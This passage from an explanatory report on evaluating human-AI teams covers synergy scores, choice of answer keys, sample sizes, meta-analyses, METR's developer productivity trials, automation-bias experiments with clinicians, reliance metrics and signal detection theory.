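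Experts are harder to recruit, and those who agree may be unusual. Many of the sleep specialists whom Kraft and colleagues approached declined, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expert knowledge. The eight who accepted, for €300 each, may have been friendlier to AI than other specialists. A varied group would represent future users better, but it also requires a much larger sample (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025).

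### Who decides what is correct

Kraft and colleagues scored the same marks against two answer keys. The first was a consensus of the unaided marks of the eight participants and the specialist who originally labelled the recordings. The second was that specialist's labels alone, which came from the collection of clinical labels used to train the model. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when someone misses events or marks false ones.

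| Answer key | People alone | Model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Original clinical labels | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The model produced a clear and statistically significant gain when participants' labels were compared with the clinical labels, but no gain when they were compared with the consensus. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's suggestions, which they say moved participants towards the labelling style it had learned in training. A hospital that wants all its staff to follow one standard might value that shift, but it isn't evidence that participants found more real arousals.

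The consensus key also favors the person-alone arm, because each participant's unaided marks helped to create it. In addition, the nine specialists agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. Where possible, an evaluator should score answers against a fact established independently of everyone in the experiment, such as a biopsy result. No such fact is available for sleep arousals, so the best option is to report the scores under both keys.

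The result also depends on the scoring rule. Under the consensus key, participants found more of the true events when working with the model but also marked more false ones, and these effects cancelled out in the F1 score. On the F2 score, which penalises missed events more heavily, the eight participants' average rose from 0.62 to 0.70. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the data could report either result, so evaluators have to choose it beforehand.

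### What the interface allows

The sleep specialists used two versions of the model, one that only suggested events and one that also showed confidence scores and explanations. When the model served as a second check, pairs reached 69% of the model's own F1 score with the plain version and 90% with the fuller one. When it was available from the start, the figures were 78% and 84%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

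This evidence for explanations is weaker than it appears. Every participant used the same recording for a given condition, so the recording changed along with the interface. The model also scored higher on the recordings used with the plain version (about 0.75, compared with 0.65), which made it harder for pairs to reach a high percentage of its score. When participants had help from the start, the pairs' actual F1 scores were slightly higher with the plain version (0.58, compared with 0.54).

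An evaluator testing an interface should rotate the cases between versions. A result for one interface may not hold for another, so the report of an experiment should describe the interface, including, for example, whether participants could ask follow-up questions.

### How many participants are needed

With different people in two arms, the approximate number needed in each is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²,

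where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, divided by the standard deviation. The value of *z*₁ depends on how much risk of a false alarm the evaluator accepts, and *z*₂ on how likely the experiment should be to detect a real difference.

Suppose a law firm would pay for a model that improves accuracy by six points, and lawyers' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, so *d* is 0.5. A 5% risk of a false alarm gives *z*₁ = 1.96, and an 80% chance of detection gives *z*₂ = 0.84. Then

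*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63,

or 126 lawyers across the two arms. To detect a gain of three points, the firm would need about 250 in each. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of 0.5% for the risk of a false alarm when a claim is new, which raises 63 to 107. If every lawyer works in both arms instead, and their two scores have a correlation of 0.5, then 32 lawyers are enough.

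The number of cases matters too. If sixty-three lawyers all answer the same ten questions, their answers provide good evidence about those questions but little about others. Some experiments in the 2024 data tested people on as many as 500 images and others on as few as 15.

### What the experiments have found

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all with the three scores needed to calculate synergy. Most tested older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since done the same for generative AI. AutoAnalysis is a system in which AI agents find, screen and read new papers, extract the numbers and update the averages. The figures below come from its October 26, 2026 run, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

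| | Older experiments | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), 370 effects | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), 1,955 effects |
| Pair compared with the better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), 370 effects | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), 171 effects |

In both sets, people did better with AI than without it, but pairs did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the model alone. The two sets share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is not due to which papers the researchers happened to find.

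The two averages for generative AI mostly come from different experiments. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the model alone, and those 54 may not be typical. Most research on generative AI therefore can't show whether a pair achieved synergy.

Synergy isn't rare, even though its average is negative. Among the 315 comparisons in the 2024 data that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the pair scored higher than both the person alone and the model alone in 140, or 44%. For synergy, *I*², the share of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain, was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026. With so much variation, the average poorly predicts the result at any particular hospital or law firm.

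The strongest pattern in the 2024 data was that the pair's performance depended on which member was better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both members by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation may simply be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A stronger person can match the better score by ignoring the AI, and gains from each good suggestion they accept. A weaker person can match it only by deferring to the AI nearly every time, and lowers the pair's score whenever they wrongly override it. Average scores can't separate these explanations; that requires splitting the results by whether the model was right.

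The 2024 results also varied by type of task. Average synergy was −0.27 for decisions, where participants chose among options or gave a number, and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference was significant, but the gain for creation was based on only 34 effects and could have been zero.

Dividing up the work is the most promising approach in both analyses, although the early evidence was limited. Only three of the 106 older experiments assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on particular features of a patient's movement and the AI then produced the assessment. The pair was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, the AI passed an image to a person whenever it predicted that the person would do better. Accuracy rose to 84%, from 67%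 for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that the AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for those people wrote themselves. In the newer data, Vaccaro and colleagues found higher augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and synergy (*p* = 0.031) in experiments that divided the work.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made almost no difference to augmentation (0.62 with them, 0.65 without), but in the newer generative AI experiments, augmentation was greater when the AI explained its answer (*p* = 0.002). Perhaps explanations in ordinary language are more useful than the charts and highlighted words of older systems. But nobody assigned explanations at random across these experiments, and the experiments that included them may differ in other ways. The same caution applies to the finding that crowdworkers benefited less than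 other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately, did not correct for the number of tests, and describe the results as exploratory.

AutoAnalysis's agents could also miss a paper, misunderstand an experiment's design or copy the wrong number. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, checked samples of the same size. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are reassuring, but the samples were small. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits over the person alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so the estimated benefit of 0.53 may be too high. When the researchers removed outlying experiments, the loss against the better member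 shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained significant.

AutoAnalysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Because peer review takes time, many of the models in its data are well behind the ones people use now. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, the 2024 pattern suggests that augmentation will grow and synergy will become harder to achieve. Whether a person should then stay involved depends on more than average scores.

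### Why asking users is not enough

People can be very wrong about whether a model helps them, although asking them would be much cheaper than running a comparison. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that shows this, run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random, with equal odds, whether they could use AI tools for each one.

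Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and after finishing, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The developers recorded how long each task took, so the 19% also depends on what they reported. But the researchers compared the tasks done with AI to those done without it. When the developers estimated the overall effect themselves, they had to imagine how long each task would have taken under the other condition.

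The trial had no model-alone arm, so it measured augmentation in speed but not synergy. It also covered only experienced developers working on large projects with strict standards, using tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues said at the time that later models might speed up the same developers.

People still report large gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave median estimates of between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of ten times or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

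### When people won't work without the model

METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 to update the result (METR, 2026). It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates reverse the direction of the first trial's result, but both intervals include zero.

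METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found it difficult to say how long a task had taken.

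Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, so the average saving is 27%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 40 out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 80 tasks is only 19%. Assigning those 80 at random can't correct the error, because the other 20 never entered the trial.

METR is considering several other designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, but would cost more. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more developers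 to detect the same effect.

METR (2026) also tried to estimate the gain without a person-alone arm. A language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. The researcher who ran the analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

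An evaluator who can't find people willing to work alone can still compare the pair with the model. If the pair scores lower than the model, it has not achieved synergy, whatever the people would have scored alone. If it scores higher, the evaluator still needs to test people alone, because they might have scored even higher without the model.

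## Testing cases where the model is wrong

The average from a three-arm experiment mostly reflects the cases where the model is right, because those are usually the majority. Suppose a model that sorts patients by urgency is right in 95% of cases, and two groups of nurses use it. The first group reaches the right conclusion in 97% of the cases where the model is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. For the second group, the figures are 95% and 80%. Their overall averages are 93.2% and 94.3%. The second group catches four times as many of the model's mistakes, but an evaluator who looked only at the averages might attribute the gap of about one point to chance.

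A random sample of cases also contains few of the model's mistakes. A nurse who works through 20 typical cases will see one wrong answer on average, and more than a third of nurses will see none. An evaluator therefore has to find cases the model gets wrong and include enough of them to see how people respond. Alberdi and colleagues assembled a second set of mammograms for this reason.

### Choosing the cases

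The evaluator runs the model on a large pool of past cases whose outcomes are known. If the model gives each patient a percentage risk of an emergency, the evaluator judges each prediction by how far it was from what happened. The evaluator then picks cases from the whole range of accuracy.

| What happened to the patient | Strong prediction | Mediocre prediction | Misleading prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
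| Emergency | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| No emergency | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Both rows matter because if every misleading prediction were a missed emergency, a nurse who worried about everybody would seem very good at spotting the model's mistakes. A language model's answers have no simple numerical measure of error, so experts have to grade them. They might count a complete and correct answer as strong, one that omits an important exception as mediocre, and a confident wrong diagnosis as misleading.

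People also need to work through the same cases without the model, because the cases where it misleads them may be hard for everyone. Evaluators can use these unaided scores to find the most informative cases, which are those that people find easy but the model gets wrong. If people fail on these with the model's help, working with it has made them do worse than they would alone.

### The experiment with nurses

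Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published an experiment of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) calls it one of the largest in the field. It used Joint Activity Testing, a method that their laboratory has developed since 2020. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method measures how well people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases. The evaluator plots performance against challenge and looks for a point where performance collapses. The shape of the curve is meant to help predict what will happen in untested situations.

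The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care, with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four conditions:

- no help from AI
- a predicted percentage risk that the patient would need emergency care
- notes by the AI marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
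- both the prediction and the notes

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good judgement meant high concern for patients who later had an emergency and low concern for the others.

The researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Participants easily handled some cases alone that the algorithm struggled with, but they consistently misjudged these cases once they saw its misleading predictions.

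The notes did little to prevent this. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it overwhelmed any effect the notes had.

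A loss of more than 100% sounds impossible, but these percentages don't measure accuracy. They compare the change in participants' concern with how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart without AI:

effect = change in concern in the right direction / unaided gap in concern between emergency and other patients

Suppose that without AI, nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. If a good prediction raises their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8, the effect is 1.8 / 3, or +60%. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 3.76, slightly below their usual average for other patients, the effect is −3.24 / 3, or −108%.

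The nurses' mistake is understandable. If a tool is usually right and a nurse can't tell when it is wrong, it is sensible to move towards its prediction every time and accept some errors on misleading cases. However, the nurses did have the information they needed, since they judged some of the same patients well without the prediction. The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. The researchers conclude that AI changed how the nurses thought, and that laziness or deliberate delegation was not the cause, but ratings of concern can't easily show this.

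The experiment has other limits. It used only ten cases, with very few at each end of the range, so the largest gains and losses could depend on a handful of unusual patients. Nearly all the participants were students, although the analysis took differences in clinical experience into account. They only rated their concern, whereas a nurse on a ward might check the patient again, ask a colleague or respond to an alarm.

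### When the losses cancel the gains

A hospital will want to know how often a model can mislead its nurses before it does more harm than good. Take 60 as the gain from a good prediction and 108 as the loss from a misleading one, the midpoints of the two ranges. If a share *p* of cases mislead and the rest are good, the average effect is

60(1 − *p*) − 108*p* = 60 − 168*p*.

This reaches zero when *p* is 60 / 168, or about 36%.

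These figures come from the extremes of the experiment, so the calculation is only illustrative. Real predictions are often mediocre and probably have smaller effects in both directions. If half of all predictions were mediocre and made no difference, the benefit would disappear once 18% of all predictions were misleading, because fewer good predictions would be left to offset the bad ones.

The average is more worrying below the break-even point, because it obscures the harm in misleading cases. When 10% of cases are misleading, the average effect is +43, which most hospitals would regard as a success. But for one patient in ten, the nurses' judgement would still be worse by more than the gap between emergency and other patients.

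The average also treats a gain and a loss of the same size as equally important. If a hospital thinks losing a point of judgement does five times as much harm as gaining one does good, it should count the loss as 540, which makes the break-even share 60 / 600, or 10%. The right weight depends on the patients and what happens next, and a hospital can't work it out from a test of nurses' judgement.

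### Counting who changed their mind

A rating of concern from 0 to 10 can move a little towards a prediction, but many tasks have a definite answer. For each case in these tasks, the evaluator can record whether the person's first answer, the model's advice and the person's final answer are right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations.

Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions this way. The doctor's first answers are right in 70 cases and the model's answers are right in 80.

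| First answer | Model's advice | Final answer | Cases | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Kept a right answer that the model shared |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Dropped a right answer that the model shared |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Switched to the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Rejected the right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Held firm against wrong advice |
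| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Gave up a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Found the right answer despite the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Kept a wrong answer that the model shared |

The pair is right in 56 + 15 + 7 = 78 cases. It does eight points better than the doctor alone and two points worse than the model alone, so there is augmentation but no synergy. In nine of the 22 errors in the table, the doctor rejected good advice, in seven the doctor accepted bad advice, and in six neither of them had the right answer.

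Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that the doctor ends up adopting, which is (7 + 6) / 20, or 65%. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the doctor rejects, which is 9 / 80, or 11%. These rates are much more informative than the 78%, but their weakness is that they include cases where the doctor already agreed with the model. In the six cases where both were wrong, the doctor already had the wrong answer and didn't get it from the model. In 56 of the 80 cases where the model was right, the doctor could follow it without changing their own answer.

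Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only the cases where the person and the model first disagree. They define two rates:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the model right, the share where the person switched (15 / 24, or 62.5%)
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the model wrong, the share where the person held firm (7 / 14, or 50%)

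Measured this way, over-reliance falls from 65% to 50% and under-reliance rises from 11% to 37.5%, although the doctor's behavior is the same. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used the first approach and ten used the second. The other two used a third scheme, in which researchers name all eight combinations and assess whether the machine's influence was helpful or harmful. A reader comparing over-reliance in two papers needs to check which denominator each one used.

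Both versions are worth reporting. The narrower rates are better evidence of whether advice changed somebody's mind for better or worse. But a hospital can't ignore the six cases where the doctor and the model were both wrong. The model might have made the doctor more certain of a mistake, and a less certain doctor might have ordered another test.

Both versions are more useful than how often the person agrees with the model, which eight of the 22 studies reported. The doctor's final answer matches the model's in 84 of the 100 cases, but the model was wrong in 13 of those.

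Measuring the narrower rates requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and asking for that first answer can change how they use the advice. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies tested mostly lay people and that seven used simulated AI. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a doctor or lawyer would accept a real model's mistakes.

### Good judgement or stubbornness

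A person can get a perfect score on one of these rates without any skill, by never changing an answer (relative self-reliance) or by always following the model (relative AI reliance). Skill means switching more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, answering before and after seeing the model's advice on each one. Half also saw which words had influenced the model. The researchers report the share of wrong advice that people resisted, and the rest is the share they gave in to.

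| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
| Hotel reviews, advice with explanations | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |
| The doctor in the example | 62.5% | 50.0% | 12.5 points |

People in the first group resisted wrong advice 72% of the time, but they resisted right advice almost as often (first row of the table), so they seem to have stuck with their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. Those answers were right only about 55% of the time, on a task where guessing gives 50%, so people had little basis for telling good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues instead read the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

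The explanations may have helped. They raised the rate of switching to right advice by nine points, a result on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), while switching to wrong advice rose by two points, which was not significant. But a more recent experiment, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Explanations raised the overall share of cases in which people relied on advice appropriately by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations, compared with 40.0% without them.

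### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

The usual measures can suggest both that a person relies on the model too little and that they rely on it too much. If the pair does worse than the model alone, the person would have done better by following the model every time, which suggests too little reliance. Yet researchers often find that most of the pair's errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this contradiction comes from failing to separate how often a person follows the model from whether they follow it on the right cases.

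They define the level of reliance as the probability that the person chooses the model's answer, given that the two disagree:

*γ* = Pr(final answer = model's answer | model's answer ≠ person's first answer).

The doctor and the model disagreed in 24 + 14 = 38 cases, and the doctor followed the model in 15 + 7 = 22 of them, so *γ* is 58%. A perfect judge would have followed the model only in the 24 cases where it was right, or 63%. By this definition the doctor relies on the model slightly too little, even though the doctor switched to a wrong answer in 7 of the 14 cases where the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong.

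Guo and colleagues then work out what each problem costs. They imagine a judge who has to follow the model as often as the doctor did but chooses the best cases for it. With only 22 chances to follow the model, that judge uses them all on cases where it is right and misses the other two, for a score of 56 + 22 + 14 = 92. With no limit, a perfect judge would score 94. The doctor's 78 therefore falls short by 16 points:

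- 94 − 92 = 2 points from following the model too rarely (reliance loss)
- 92 − 78 = 14 points from following it on the wrong cases (discrimination loss)

To compare different experiments, Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the most that a perfect judge could gain over the better member working alone. Here that gain is 94 − 80 = 14 points, so the reliance loss becomes 0.14 and the discrimination loss becomes 1.

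The difference affects what a hospital does next. Telling the doctor to trust the model more, or less, would address only the smaller loss. Helping the doctor see which answers are doubtful could do much more.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

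The method credits the ideal judge with spotting every mistake, even one that nobody could have noticed from the information available, and this weakness also affects the doctor's 14 points. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a more cautious version, which groups similar cases and lets the judge learn only what usually works for each group. They report that their conclusions held up. Their payoff measure also accounts for how serious each mistake is, unlike a simple count of right and wrong answers.

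### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, while seeing ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

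| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestions were correct, but when they were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as likely as the least experienced to answer correctly. A test without wrong suggestions would have made the three groups look about equally good at using the system.

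The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the help the radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because they always saw a suggestion. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the films correctly without a suggestion, the help would be about 20 points and the harm about 40.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a later study that did include unaided readings. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Alberdi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but this study used the same readers in both conditions.

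A language model can produce fluent arguments for its mistakes, so it might mislead people more easily than a tool that gives only a number or a mark on a film. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

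Blinded physicians scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group that saw unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group that saw recommendations with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Participating physicians named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

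These averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because half of the second group's recommendations contained none. If both groups did equally well on those patients, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of making flawed advice available. The effect of reading it was probably larger.

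As Sánchez points out, everybody in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but not whether it helped. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so the physicians with flawed advice may have done worse than they would have alone, but the trial can't confirm it. Models newer than GPT-4o probably make fewer errors of the kind the researchers inserted, so physicians using them would get wrong advice less often, but wouldn't necessarily be better at recognising it.

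Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases, so the problem may have little to do with whether the advice comes from an AI. An evaluator who wants to know whether a hospital's AI is unusually persuasive could add a similar comparison.

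### Whether planted errors change people's trust

All these experiments included far more errors than the participants would meet in normal work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong. In the trial in Pakistan, researchers put errors into half of one group's recommendations. Schemmer and colleagues had a model that was right 86% of the time, but they selected reviews so that it was right on only half. A sceptic can object that people adjust to the tool they are using, so a test with this many errors shows little about how they would treat a good model.

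The objection is sound, but such tests don't necessarily exaggerate the danger. People who notice many errors should become more suspicious and catch more of them than they would at work, in which case the real problem is worse than the test suggests. But a test could also exaggerate the danger. Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions, which may have given the radiologists more confidence in the system than it deserved. Participants also don't always find out how bad the advice is, since Schemmer and colleagues told people nothing about the model's accuracy and gave them no feedback after the two practice reviews.

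An evaluator can correct for the number of errors, provided that people's behaviour stays the same. The doctor in the example was right in 71 of the 80 cases where the model was right (88.75%) and 7 of the 20 where it was wrong (35%). If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the pair's expected score is

0.8875(1 − *e*) + 0.35*e*.

This pair would score 62% on a test where half the advice is wrong. It scores 78% at the model's actual error rate of 20%, and would score 86% with a model that made the same kinds of errors at a rate of 5%. The 62% means little on its own, because the evaluator chose how many errors to include. A report should therefore give the pair's rates for correct and incorrect advice separately, and calculate any overall score from the error rate expected in use.

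The evaluator can also test whether behaviour does stay the same. One check needs no extra data, provided the cases are in random order: if participants become more suspicious as they meet more errors, they should hold firm against the model more often late in the session than early on. A better check uses two groups, who both work through the same 40 cases. The model is wrong in 12 cases for one group and in only two of those 12 for the other, and the two shared errors appear at the same points in the session. If the groups do equally well on the shared errors, the extra errors probably didn't matter much. If the group with fewer errors does worse, its results are the better guide to normal work.

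Testing at a realistic error rate takes more participants because each one sees few errors. To observe 240 responses to wrong advice, an evaluator needs 20 participants if each sees 12 errors, but 120 if each sees two. For most hospitals, the practical choice is to run a large test with many errors and a smaller one with few.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. A researcher who invents a wrong diagnosis may make it easier or harder to spot than the model's own mistakes. Where possible, the evaluator should first run the model on a large pool of past cases and use the mistakes it actually made. This becomes harder as models improve, because if a model is wrong once in 500 cases, finding 20 mistakes takes about 10,000 cases.

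The nurse study's researchers warn in AI Frontiers against fixing such mistakes one by one and then declaring the system safe, because every test misses some failures and a fix can introduce new ones. They recommend helping people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. To test whether people can do this, an evaluator has to withhold some of the misleading cases from the developers and use them only after the fixes are in place.

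## Working out how well the pair could do

An evaluator needs to estimate how well a pair could have done, because a score of 78% could be close to the pair's best or far below it. In the 100-case example, the doctor scored 78%, while a perfect judge choosing between the same answers would have scored 94%. If the doctor and the model had made more of their mistakes on the same patients, that limit would have been lower and 78% would have been closer to it. For questions with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, evaluators usually start with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines tell two states of the world apart.

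### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A radiologist who looks for tumours can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Tumour | No tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist answers yes | Hit | False alarm |
| Radiologist answers no | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of scans with a tumour that get a yes, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy scans that get a yes.

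The theory assumes that each scan gives the radiologist some amount of evidence for a tumour. Scans with tumours give more on average, but the amount varies along a bell curve in both groups and the curves overlap, so some healthy scans look more suspicious than some with tumours. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the radiologist needs before answering yes. Sensitivity, written *d'*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

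*d'* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(69%) is 0.5, *z*(84%) is 1 and *z*(31%) is −0.5. A radiologist with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a *d'* of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

The criterion has its own measure,

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)],

which is zero for this radiologist, negative for someone who leans towards yes and positive for someone who leans towards no. Suppose the radiologist starts to worry about missed tumours and lowers the criterion by half a standard deviation. Hits rise to 84% and false alarms to 50%, and *d'* is still 1. Anyone who counted only the tumours found would think the radiologist had become better at reading scans.

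If half the scans show tumours and the judge favours neither answer, a judge with a *d'* of 1 gets 69% of the scans right, rising to 84% for a *d'* of 2 and 93% for a *d'* of 3. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note that the theory applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together, so an evaluator can measure all three on the same scale.

### Setting an alarm for the person who hears it

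An alarm going off can be poor evidence that something is wrong, even if the alarm is very sensitive. For example, an alarm with a *d'* of 3 might check a machine 10,000 times, 100 of them during a real fault. The settings below put its criterion one standard deviation below the neutral point, at the neutral point, and one standard deviation above it.

| Setting | Faults detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
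|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99 | about 3,050 | 3% |
| Neutral | 93 | about 660 | 12% |
| Strict | 69 | about 60 | 53% |

The alarm is equally sensitive in all three rows. With the lenient setting, it detects nearly every fault, but 97 of every 100 alarms are false, so an operator would have good reason to respond slowly. In *Alarm system management*, Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015) encourage hospitals to measure directly how informative their alarms are.

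The strict setting isn't automatically better, because the operator has evidence too. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the alarm and the operator as two noisy channels whose errors partly overlap. Designers usually chose the setting that gave the alarm the best detection and false alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best results for the alarm and operator together.

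The alarm setting that produces the fewest errors by itself may not be the best one for the pair. Suppose a fault is present in 10% of checks, and the alarm and the operator each have a *d'* of 2 and independent evidence. Alone, the alarm makes the fewest errors with a fairly strict criterion of 1.1, which gives 70 per 1,000 checks, compared with 91 for a more lenient criterion of 0.5. But an operator who makes the best use of the alarm makes 51 errors per 1,000 checks with the strict setting and 47 with the lenient one. The lenient alarm passes on weaker signs of a fault, which the operator can then weigh against other evidence.

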